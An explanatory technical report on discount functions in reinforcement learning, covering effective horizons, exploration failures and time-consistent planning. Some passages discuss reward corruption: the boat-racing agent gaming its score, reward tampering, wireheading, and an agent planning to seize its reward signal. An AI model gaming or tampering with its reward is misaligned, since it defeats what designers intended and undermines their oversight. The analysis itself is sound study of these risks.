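# Temporal discounting in long-horizon agents: planning and vulnerability to reward corruption

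## Agents, rewards and discount functions

Temporal discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to model how people save and spend. Computer scientists use it to set how a learning program weighs immediate reward against later reward. The rule that sets these weights is the program's discount function. The longer a program may run, the more of its behaviour depends on this function, including what it does if it finds a way to interfere with its reward signal.

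### The agent and its rewards

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step, the agent takes an action, and its environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a number, the reward. The actions, observations and rewards so far make up the agent's history, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action from that history. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a set goal.

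Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use a smaller example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a mathematical definition of machine intelligence. In each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins. A player guesses how many heads will come up and wins the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 dollar or nothing. The best policy for fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a good policy has to use the history, since only past tosses reveal the bias.

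The goal of collecting as much reward as possible does not determine what an agent should do unless we also specify how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the quick agent has collected about 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and stays ahead after that (own calculation).

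A discount function settles this. Write d(k,t) for the weight that an agent gives at time k to a reward arriving at time t. The value of a policy at time k is then the expected weighted sum

V(k) = d(k,k)·r(k) + d(k,k+1)·r(k+1) + d(k,k+2)·r(k+2) + …

and the agent follows the policy with the highest value. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, which costs little generality: as Leike notes, one can rescale any bounded rewards into that range without changing which policy is best.

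### Why an endless unweighted sum fails

The simplest choice is to give every reward the weight 1. This works if the agent's life has a known end. Without an end, the sum can be infinite and no longer rank policies. For example, earning half a point per step forever and earning a full point per step forever both add up to infinity. The long-run average does distinguish these two policies, but it is unaffected by the rewards in any finite stretch. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that, in many simple environments, an agent could therefore do anything for its first k steps, behave perfectly afterwards, and have the same average as an agent that behaved perfectly from the start.

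*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example of a worse failure. At each step, an agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or collect. The first time it collects, at step k, it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k, which is 1/2 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step always increases this reward, by 1/(k(k+1)), so an agent that lives for m steps should wait until step m to collect. As m grows without limit, so does the best step at which to collect. An agent that lives forever and weighs all rewards equally therefore never collects, and receives zero when it could have received almost 1.

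Hutter gives a second version under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". For every √l consecutive days of work, an agent earns l days of holiday, and only holidays carry reward. With 110 days to live, the best plan is 10 days of work followed by 100 of holiday; alternating two days of work with four of holiday would give about 73. An agent with no last day works forever. Economists met the same problem in the theory of saving. If savings earn interest and people do not discount, the theory implies that they should put off all consumption forever, a result that Tjalling Koopmans called the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, object that this assumes infinite lifespans and people who hardly tire of extra consumption. The objection is a good one for humans, but it is much weaker for an artificial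 agent that has no set lifespan and whose reward is, by construction, a number to add up.

With discounting, the waiting agent, whose reward at step k is 1 − 1/k, eventually collects. If each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.95, waiting another step is worthwhile only while k is below 1/√(1−0.95), or about 4.5, so the agent collects at step 5 and receives 0.8. With a multiplier of 0.9999, it waits about a hundred steps and receives 0.99 (own calculation). A multiplier closer to 1 leads to a larger reward, but at exactly 1 the agent never collects.

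### Samuelson's model and the main discount functions

The weighted sum goes back to a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. In his discounted utility model, a person at time t values a stream of consumption at

U(t) = Σ D(n)·u(c(t+n)), with D(n) = (1/(1+ρ))ⁿ,

where u is the well-being that consumption c gives at the moment it happens, n is the delay and ρ is the discount rate. Earlier economists had explained patience by a crowd of motives, among them the wish to leave a bequest, the uncertainty of life and the discomfort of self-denial. Samuelson's ρ compressed them all into one number. He did not claim much for the result. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he disavowed any link to welfare. Frederick and colleagues put the model's success down to its simplicity and its likeness to the formula for compound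 interest.

In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) list several assumptions of this model, including that the agent cannot prefer a steady life to one with ups and downs and the same total, and that the weights cannot change as the agent ages. They drop the second assumption by letting the agent use a different set of weights at each time k, which is why d(k,t) has two arguments, but they keep the weighted sum. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the sum some independent support by proving that any preferences satisfying a list of axioms can be described by an expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor that may vary from one transition to the next.

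Lattimore and Hutter's notation covers all the discount functions that matter in what follows.

Geometric, or exponential, discounting sets d(k,t) = γᵗ with γ between 0 and 1, so each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. This is Samuelson's rule, with γ = 1/(1+ρ), and nearly all reinforcement learning theory uses it. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) characterises it as the family in which the relative weight of two rewards depends only on the gap between them, not on when the agent compares them.

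Hyperbolic discounting sets d(k,t) = 1/(1+κ(t−k)). The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and a larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted. The form comes from psychology, where George Ainslie, Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed versions of it between 1975 and 1987. In a survey by Richard Thaler, the median amounts people wanted in place of $15 now were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These amounts imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent, whereas a geometric discounter would have the same rate at every delay. But the evidence that rates decline comes mostly from short delays. When Frederick and colleagues left out studies with horizons of a year or less, the trend across studies vanished. The hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity over an endless future, so for an agent that runs forever Lattimore and Hutter raise the expression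 to a power β above 1.

Power discounting sets d(k,t) = t^(−β), again with β above 1, where t is the agent's age when the reward arrives, not the delay until it. An old agent therefore discounts the next hundred steps much less than a young one does. Hutter was interested in this rule because he disliked presetting a time scale. Setting γ = 0.95 fixes the scale at 1/(1−γ) = 20 steps for every task, whereas under power discounting the scale grows with the agent's age.

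Two cruder rules use only the weights 1 and 0. With a fixed lifetime, the agent gives weight 1 to every reward before a fixed date m and 0 to the rest. With a constant horizon, it gives weight 1 to rewards in the next H steps and 0 to later ones, so the window moves forward at each step.

The table gives the weight of a reward after a delay of 1, 10 and 100 steps, relative to a reward now (own calculation).

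| Discount function | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.1, β = 2 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Power, β = 2, at age 10 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Power, β = 2, at age 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Fixed lifetime, m = 1,050, at age 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed lifetime, m = 1,050, at age 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
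| Constant horizon, H = 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hyperbolic agents start out less patient than the geometric one and end up more patient. The third and fourth rows agree exactly because, at age k, power weights relative to the present are 1/(1+n/k)^β for a delay of n, which is the hyperbolic formula with κ = 1/k. At any single moment, a power discounter therefore has the same weights as some hyperbolic discounter. Their weights diverge over time because the hyperbolic agent restarts its curve at every step, while the power discounter moves along a curve fixed at the outset. This difference determines whether an agent is time consistent, meaning that its later choices agree with its earlier plans.

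### Reasons for discounting, and an alternative

The usual reasons for discounting vary. In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore interpret the discount factor γ as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick to bound an infinite sum. As an interest rate, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a return of about 5.3 per cent per step. As a survival probability, it means each step has a one-in-twenty chance of being the agent's last. As a mathematical trick, it gives an agent that earns 1 at every step forever a discounted total of 20 instead of an infinite total.

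Kaelbling and colleagues thought geometric discounting was popular mainly because it is tractable. The standard way to compute values starts with a guess for every situation and repeatedly replaces it with the reward now plus γ times the guessed value of what comes next. When γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the right values. This update, called the Bellman operator, is a contraction, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this property and the finite total reward as the mathematical advantages of discounting. Weights that fall more slowly often lack such guarantees. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric weights to other sequences only if they fall faster than geometrically, which excludes power discounting.

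None of this shows that a reward matters less just because it comes later. Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later outcome, from time preference, which is the preference for having things sooner. A chance of shutdown is a reason for time discounting but not a time preference, and it justifies γ = 0.95 only if the chance is 5 per cent per step. For an agent meant to run indefinitely, γ is mostly the designer's choice.

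Designers often omit discounting when tasks have an end. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1. An episode ends when the model finishes its answer, so the sum of rewards is finite without discounting, and a γ below 1 would only favour short answers. Most convergence proofs assumed γ < 1 and so did not cover this practice, but Lee and Ryu (2025) analysed the undiscounted case in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*. In the terms used above, such training resembles a fixed lifetime of one episode, and it offers no guidance on discounting for an agent whose episode never ends.

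Legg and Hutter proposed dropping the discount function even for agents that run forever. They observe that it keeps the sum of rewards finite and sets a preference between early and late reward. If one admits only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, the sum is finite without weights, and an environment can express a preference for quick results by giving smaller rewards for slow ones. This suits their purpose, since a definition of intelligence should not depend on a free parameter, and later work such as *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows them. The drawback is that it restricts which environments count. Lattimore and Hutter find the approach elegant, and more expressive than any table of weights, but note that an explicit discount function gives whoever controls the agent a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is. Without one,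 anyone hoping to use short-sightedness as a safety measure loses that control.

### True reward and observed reward

The formulas so far assume that the agent receives the correct reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer meant to encourage, from the observed reward, which is the signal the agent receives. Their first example is a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way. The trained agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, so it earned a high observed reward while losing every race.

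Any systematic gap of this kind is reward corruption. In the boat race, the gap existed before the agent began to act. An agent can also create a gap by acting on the process that produces its reward, which is called reward tampering. In the extreme case, called wireheading, the agent takes over the reward signal completely. A discount function does not distinguish any of these cases from genuine success, because its weights apply to observed reward, the only kind the agent receives.

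Discount weights do matter when the gain and loss from corruption come at different times. An agent may give up honest reward now to work on a tampering scheme that will later give it the maximum reward. Or, like an addict, it may take a burst of very high reward now and receive much lower reward afterwards. Giving less weight to distant rewards makes the first option less attractive and the second more attractive. The question is whether any discount function can keep an agent with no fixed lifetime from choosing either.

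## How far ahead each discount function makes an agent look

Geometric, hyperbolic and power weights never reach zero, so in principle an agent that uses them takes the whole future into account. In practice, most of the weight falls on a limited stretch of time. The length of that stretch determines which distant payoffs can influence the agent, and under some discount functions the length changes with the agent's age.

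### Tail weight and effective horizon

Under geometric, power and fixed-lifetime discounting, the weight of a reward depends only on the step t at which it arrives. Write this weight as w(t), and the total weight of all rewards from age k onwards as

Γ(k) = w(k) + w(k+1) + w(k+2) + …

The tail weight, Γ(k+n)/Γ(k), is the share of the total discount weight Γ(k) that lies n or more steps ahead. Dividing an agent's value by Γ(k) gives a weighted average of future rewards, which lies between 0 and 1 because the rewards do. The tail weight is the most that rewards n or more steps ahead can contribute to this average. If it is 0.01 at 100 steps, receiving the maximum reward forever from that point on, instead of nothing, raises the average by only 0.01.

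In his 2006 paper on discounted and average reward, Hutter defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which the tail weight is at most one half. One half is a convention, and Leike allows any threshold ε.

For geometric discounting, the sum of the series is Γ(k) = γᵏ/(1−γ). In the ratio Γ(k+n)/Γ(k) the factor γᵏ cancels, which leaves a tail weight of γⁿ. Setting γⁿ = 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

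n = ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

At γ = 0.95, the tail weight falls to half after 0.693/0.0513, or about 13.5, steps. This horizon is 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. It does not depend on the agent's age, so a geometric agent looks equally far ahead throughout its life. A stricter threshold gives a longer horizon. At γ = 0.95, the tail weight falls to 5 per cent after 59 steps and to 1 per cent after 90 (own calculation).

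Quadratic discounting, w(t) = 1/(t(t+1)), closely resembles power discounting with β = 2 but has a simpler sum. Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so neighbouring terms cancel and Γ(k) = 1/k. The tail weight is k/(k+n), which equals one half at n = k, so the effective horizon equals the agent's age. Hutter finds this appealing and remarks that people aged k years seem to rarely plan much more than k years ahead.

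For power discounting in general, approximating the sum by an integral gives Γ(k) ≈ k^(1−β)/(β−1). The tail weight is then about (1+n/k)^(1−β), which falls to one half at n ≈ (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1)·k. The horizon is again proportional to age, but the factor depends heavily on β, at 0.41 for β = 3, 1 for β = 2, 3 for β = 1.5 and 1,023 for β = 1.1 (own calculation).

The weights 1/t would correspond to β = 1, but their sum is infinite. Hutter's near-harmonic rule, w(t) = 1/(t·ln²t), falls just fast enough for the sum from age k onward to be finite, at about 1/ln k. The weight remaining after n steps is half of this sum when ln(k+n) = 2·ln k, or k+n = k². At age 1,000, such an agent looks about a million steps ahead.

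Leike's table of horizons includes a subgeometric discount function whose horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Its weights are e^(−√t)/√t, and the weights from time k onward sum to about 2e^(−√k). Half of that sum remains after n steps, where √(k+n) = √k + ln 2, so n ≈ 1.39√k + 0.48 (own calculation; Leike's formula has half this coefficient on √k, apparently by mistake).

The table below combines this rule with the five in Hutter's table. The last column is this report's own calculation, using γ = 0.95, a lifetime of m = 1,050 and β = 1.5.

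| Discount function | Weight w(t) | Remaining weight Γ(k) | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon Γ(k)/w(k) | Effective horizon at age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to m, then 0 | m−k+1 | (m−k+1)/2 | m−k+1 | 26 |
| Geometric | γᵗ | γᵏ/(1−γ) | ln 2/ln(1/γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 14 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | ≈ 2e^(−√k) | ≈ 1.39√k | ≈ 2√k | 45 |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/k | k | k+1 | 1,000 |
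| Power | t^(−β) | ≈ k^(1−β)/(β−1) | ≈ (2^(1/(β−1))−1)·k | ≈ k/(β−1) | about 3,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t·ln²t) | ≈ 1/ln k | ≈ k² | ≈ k·ln k | about 1 million |

Hutter defines a second measure, the quasi-horizon, which his theorems use because it is easier to handle. It is the number of steps the remaining discount weight would cover if every step had the same weight as the present one.

Hyperbolic discounting does not fit the table because its curve restarts at every step. This keeps its horizon constant, as in geometric discounting, but its tail is much heavier. With κ = 0.1 and β = 2, half the weight lies within 10 steps and 95 per cent within about 180. A geometric agent with the same 10-step horizon reaches 95 per cent after 44 steps (own calculation).

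### Payoffs beyond the horizon

The agent from the earlier example can either earn 0.9 per step immediately, or explore for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 per step and then earn 1.0 per step. If T is the tail weight at 80 steps, exploring is worth about 0.2(1−T) + T, which exceeds 0.9 only if T is above 0.875. A geometric agent therefore needs γ above 0.9983, or an effective horizon of more than 400 steps. A quadratic agent that must choose once and for all will explore if it is older than 560 steps (own calculation).

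Raising γ solves this problem, but the problem returns if the exploration phase is longer. For any γ below 1, γⁿ approaches 0 as n grows, so every fixed horizon is too short for some task. Hutter gives the example that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The agent cannot detect this shortcoming, because turning down the longer project is correct under its own discount weights. It also turns down distant payoffs that come from tampering, and in that case a short horizon is an advantage.

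A longer horizon does not always make an agent more willing to wait. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one branch gives a reward of 10 at once, while the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below this range, the agent gives too little weight to the 50 to wait for it. Above it, the loss counts almost as much as the gain, so the agent chooses the immediate 10. Increasing γ therefore changes the decision twice, and predicting what a more far-sighted agent will do requires knowing when all the gains and losses arrive.

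### Long-run averages and linear growth

Designers often judge a system by its average reward over a long run, while the agent maximises discounted reward. Hutter's 2006 theorems give conditions under which the two measures agree. Let U(m) be the average reward over the first m steps and V(k) the discounted value at age k, divided by Γ(k) as above. Hutter's main theorem is that if U(m) and V(k) both converge as m and k grow, their limits are equal. This holds for every sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 and every discount function whose weights have a finite sum and never increase.

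However, one limit can exist without the other. Suppose the rewards come in runs that lengthen by one step each time: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on. The average tends to 1/2, because each run becomes short compared with all the steps before it. Under geometric discounting, the value keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 0, because once the runs are much longer than the agent's horizon, the value at the start of a run depends almost entirely on that run. Under quadratic discounting, the horizon grows faster than the runs, so the value averages over more and more of them and also tends to 1/2.

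The opposite can happen when the runs double in length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s. The latest run always makes up a large part of the history, so the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The near-harmonic horizon grows like k², fast enough to span an increasing number of runs, so the near-harmonic value tends to 1/2.

If the quasi-horizon grows in proportion to age or faster, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average reward does. If it grows in proportion to age or more slowly, the average reward has a limit whenever the discounted value does. Under power discounting, the quasi-horizon grows in proportion to age, so either limit exists exactly when the other does. This is one of Hutter's reasons for recommending quadratic discounting. Quadratic discounting also keeps the agent consistent with its own plans, unlike a fixed-length window that moves forward with the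 agent.

### Exploration and the worse arm

These theorems take the rewards as given, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment must also learn what rewards are available. The simplest version of this problem is the bandit, a choice between slot machines, or arms, with unknown payoffs. A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a probability to each possible environment, updates these probabilities as it learns, and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. It explores only when it expects the later rewards, weighted by its discount function, to make up for any reward it gives up now.

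Geometric discounting can keep an agent from looking far enough ahead to explore. In Leike's example, one arm always gives a reward of 1−ε. Of n other arms, one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent does not know which is which. If n is at least three and ε is below (1−γ)/(2−γ), a Bayes-optimal agent with geometric discounting pulls the known arm forever.

For γ = 0.95, the threshold is about 0.048. Suppose the known arm gives a reward of 0.96 per step, and one of ten other arms gives 0.04 more. Trying the others in turn takes 4.5 failures on average, which lose about 4.3 points. The better arm makes up this loss after about 108 steps, and every later step is a net gain. But at γ = 0.95, all the steps beyond the 108th have a combined weight of only 0.4 per cent. As a discounted average per step, searching is worth 0.80 and staying with the known arm 0.96, whatever the agent's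 age. A quadratic agent with the same beliefs plays the known arm at first, starts searching at around age 215, and keeps the better arm once it has found it (own calculation).

A higher γ would fix this particular search, but Hutter notes that for any γ below 1 there are bandits in which the Bayes-optimal policy can get stuck on a worse arm.

The quadratic agent may have the same information about the arms at ages 100 and 300 and still choose differently, so its policy needs its age as an input. *Decoupling Time and Risk* makes the general point that an agent has to include elapsed time in its state representation to optimise a non-geometric objective correctly.

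In an earlier paper, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that a growing horizon prevents this failure in a large class of environments. They are ergodic Markov decision processes. "Markov" means that the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. "Ergodic", in this paper, means that some policy visits every state infinitely often, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent's beliefs cover a countable set of such environments that includes the true one, its value converges to that of an agent that knew the environment from the start, provided that

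w(k+1)/w(k) → 1 as k grows.

The proof first constructs a cruder agent that also succeeds. At age k, this agent ignores everything it has learned, acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for that estimate. Under the condition above, the random phase can keep getting longer while its share of the remaining weight shrinks towards zero. A quadratic agent aged 10,000 can explore for 100 steps while using up at most 1 per cent of its remaining weight. For a geometric agent with γ = 0.95, the same 100 steps use up 99.4 per cent at any age (own calculation). A second theorem shows that if any policies succeed across the whole set of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

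Quadratic, power, near-harmonic and subgeometric weights satisfy the condition. Geometric weights do not, because the ratio of successive weights is always γ. A bandit is an ergodic process with a single state, so the theorem also covers bandits.

According to Leike, the bounded horizon causes problems in these environments. A Bayes-optimal agent may start with a prior that assigns high probability to disaster if it ever leaves its current routine. As long as the routine yields some reward, the agent never tests this belief. An agent with a growing horizon eventually tests it in any ergodic environment. A one-step horizon also avoids the problem, because the agent gives no weight to later punishment. Leike notes that this is enough for sequence prediction, where each prediction is rewarded immediately.

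### The price of a growing horizon

The assumption that no mistake is permanent is strong. Hutter himself observes that the real world is not ergodic, since losing an arm is irreversible. Without this assumption, a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age becomes a disadvantage.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. Such policies exist under geometric discounting but not under quadratic discounting, and no computer could run them.

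The proof uses two environments. In the first, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. The second behaves identically unless the agent plays "down" continuously from some late age t until age 2t, which unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". To discover the difference, the agent must explore for as long as it has already lived. If it does so infinitely often, its average in the first environment stays below the optimum by a fixed amount. If it eventually stops, it misses the unlocked reward in the second environment and falls short by at least 1/8. A quadratic agent values the distant reward enough that missing it is a serious error, but checking for it takes a fixed fraction of the agent's life.

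An agent with geometric discounting needs much shorter periods of exploration. Lattimore and Hutter's policy starts a burst of random exploration at step k with probability 1/k and continues it for about log k steps. The bursts eventually exceed any fixed horizon, while the share of time they take tends to zero. But the standard of optimality is lenient, because it measures the agent's shortfall from its current position. An agent that enters a trap it cannot escape counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there.

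Leike's results suggest a compromise between a fixed horizon and one that grows linearly with age. Regret is the total undiscounted reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy. In one theorem, regret per step tends to zero if three conditions hold: the agent's expected shortfall in discounted value vanishes, the environment allows recovery from mistakes, and the discount weights are positive and never increase, with a horizon that grows more slowly than age. Geometric discounting satisfies the third condition, but its fixed horizon leaves the same time for recovery at every age, so recovery has to become ever easier. The subgeometric rule also satisfies it, and its horizon grows without limit, which gives the agent more and more time to recover. If the horizon grew linearly, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of it on exploration, each time losing reward in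 proportion to all the reward so far.

Thompson sampling can make an agent explore without changing its discount function. It picks one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall tends to zero in any countable class of environments that includes the true one, under any discount function with a finite sum. In the slot-machine example, it tries about half of the unknown arms on average before it finds the best one. A Bayes-optimal agent with geometric discounting would skip those trials because they lower its expected discounted reward. The failure to explore thus comes from combining a short horizon with strict maximisation, and a designer can change either one.

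### A learner that needs a bounded horizon

Most theoretical agents of this kind choose actions using a model of their environment. AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, has no such model. It learns to predict the discounted reward that follows each action over a fixed window of H steps. It usually chooses the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random a small fixed fraction of the time. The paper proves that, with probability 1, AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below any chosen tolerance if its initial set of predictors contains the correct one and its settings are fine enough.

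The window has to cover nearly all of the discount weight. For a tolerance of 0.1 at γ = 0.95, the theorem requires the weight beyond the window to be at most 0.0005, so the window must be at least 149 steps long (own calculation). The agent can learn from an action only after those steps have passed, because it doesn't know the discounted reward it has to predict until then.

The paper's extension to other discount functions requires w(t+1)/w(t) to eventually stay below some λ < 1. The horizon then has one upper limit for all ages, so a single window is enough. Power, quadratic, near-harmonic and subgeometric discounting all fail this condition because their ratios tend to 1. Under quadratic discounting, a tail weight of 0.0005 requires a window about 2,000 times the agent's age. An agent aged 1,000 would have to wait two million steps to find out how one action had turned out (own calculation).

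Hutter's theorem for Bayes-optimal agents assumes that the ratio tends to 1, and AIQI's guarantee assumes that it stays away from 1, so no discount function satisfies both conditions. The two results are compatible because they concern different learning methods and each gives only sufficient conditions. Nobody has shown that a model-free agent with a growing horizon must fail. For now, a designer who wants AIQI's guarantee has to accept a bounded horizon, so some worthwhile projects will lie too far ahead for the agent to undertake.

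## When an agent keeps to its own plans

Many people would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. If both payments are delayed by another three years, many of them prefer the $50. In *Temporal Discounting and Preference Reversals in Choice Between Delayed Outcomes*, Green and colleagues (1994) produced such reversals by adding the same delay to two hypothetical payments. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* describes an experiment in which 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both drew nearer.

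Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern. With κ = 0.1 per day, $50 in three weeks is worth about $16 today, so the agent prefers $20 now. If the $20 is three years away and the $50 comes three weeks later, the extra three weeks add little to the delay, and the $50 is worth almost two and a half times as much as the $20. The agent switches from preferring the $50 to preferring the $20 four days before the $20 is due (own calculation). A geometric discounter never switches, because the three extra weeks multiply the value of the $50 by the same factor however far away both payments are.

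Hyperbolic discounting is a problem for a long-horizon agent because its plans stop predicting what it will do. The agent plans to wait for the $50 and may give up other things because of that plan. Then it takes the $20, although it has learned nothing new.

### Delay and date

The economist Robert Strotz (1955) set out the problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, knows everything relevant in advance, and may revise the plan at any moment. Whether the person sticks to the plan depends on what determines the discount weights. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September. If the person gives it a certain weight because the date is some number of weeks away, that weight changes as the date approaches. It stays the same if he chose it because the date is his birthday.

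Strotz showed that if the weights depend only on delay, the person will keep to every plan only if discounting is geometric. He called this the harmony case. For example, the person might decide in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958, then decide again in 1957. The two decisions agree if the relative weight of 1957 and 1958 is the same both times. The delays are one and two years in 1956, and zero and one year in 1957, so the second year of delay must reduce the weight by the same factor as the first. The same argument applies to every later pair of years.

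Strulik (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, complains that later writers sometimes forgot Strotz's condition that weights depend only on delay, and concluded that all non-geometric discounting makes people inconsistent.

### The general condition

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, removed the condition and asked which discount functions are time consistent when the weights may also depend on the agent's age. Their answer is that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

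d(k,t) = α(k)·d(1,t) for every t from k onwards.

In words, the weights at every age must be a rescaling of the agent's first weights.

Rescaling is enough for the agent to keep to its plans. At age k, the value of any policy is α(k) times the value that the first weights would give to the same future rewards. Multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change their order, so the agent ranks the options still open to it just as it did at the start.

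To see that nothing less will do, suppose that the weights at age k are not a rescaling of the first weights. One possibility is that a reward at some step has positive weight at one age and none at the other. The agent then cares about that reward at one age and is indifferent to it at the other. Otherwise, there must be two steps, t₁ and a later t₂, whose relative weight differs between the two ages. Write

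q(1) = d(1,t₂)/d(1,t₁) and q(k) = d(k,t₂)/d(k,t₁).

Now offer the agent a choice, to be made at age k, between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. At age 1 it wants the earlier reward if r is above q(1), and at age k it wants the earlier reward if r is above q(k). Choose r halfway between these two numbers, and the agent's plan at age 1 will conflict with its choice at age k. (If r comes out above 1, dividing both rewards by r brings them back into the permitted range.)

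An example from Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, illustrates the proof. An agent with weights 1/(1+delay in days) must choose on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the two options are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday, they are worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16. The plan changes because the ratio of the payments, 16/30 or about 0.53, lies between the relative weight of Wednesday to Tuesday on Monday (2/3) and on Tuesday (1/2). If the Tuesday payment were 14 or 21 instead, the agent would keep to Monday's plan (own calculation). An inconsistent discount function causes a change of plan only when the environment offers a trade-off that falls between the earlier and later relative weights.

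Strotz's result follows from the condition for age 2. If weights depend only on delay, then d(k,t) = f(t−k) for some function f, and the condition becomes f(t−2) = α(2)·f(t−1) for every t from 2 onwards. Each further step of delay therefore divides the weight by the same number α(2), which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α(2).

Power discounting passes the test more directly. Its weights, d(k,t) = t^(−β), do not depend on k, so α(k) = 1 at every age. The same is true of fixed-lifetime, quadratic, near-harmonic and subgeometric discounting, since each attaches a weight w(t) to the step at which a reward arrives. Lattimore and Hutter point out that one can construct every time-consistent discount function this way, up to rescaling, by choosing a list of weights at the start and keeping it.

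Suppose that on Monday the agent in Miller and Yampolskiy's example fixes its weights at 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday, and then keeps them. On Tuesday, the payments are still worth 8 and 10, so it waits for the 30. Relative to a Tuesday reward, a Wednesday reward now has a weight of 2/3, whereas an agent that restarts its hyperbolic curve every morning would give it 1/2. The first agent has become more patient, as its Monday plan required.

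### What consistency requires and what it leaves open

For continuous time, *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) proves that a planner is time consistent exactly when the weighted utility, apart from a term that consumption does not affect, is the product of two factors, one depending on the date of the decision and the other on the date of consumption. Drouhin credits H. Stuart Burness with a narrower version from 1976. In one of Drouhin's examples, a person gives more weight to consumption in summer than in winter. These weights rise and fall forever, but the person always agrees with past plans about how much a given summer matters.

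Consistency thus does not limit the shape of the weights, and it does not guarantee good behaviour. A consistent agent that plans to seize control of its reward signal in a thousand steps will still plan to do so when the time comes. The practical benefit is that a consistent agent's current plan reliably predicts what it will do, provided it learns nothing new.

Weights tied to the calendar can produce quite different behaviour from geometric ones. Strulik studies planners who use the discount factor

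D(k,t) = ((1+αk)/(1+αt))^β,

which at α = 1 is power discounting with the agent's age starting at 1. He compares such a planner with a geometric one in managing a renewable resource, such as a stock of fish, after adjusting the two so that both put the same present value on a constant stream. If the geometric planner's discount rate exceeds the stock's highest growth rate, the planner runs the stock down towards extinction. The other planner's discount rate keeps falling, so at some point it drops below the growth rate, and the harvest approaches the largest that the stock can sustain. Neither ever revises its plan. Naive planners who restart their hyperbolic curve at each decision can also manage a resource into extinction, according to earlier work that Strulik cites.

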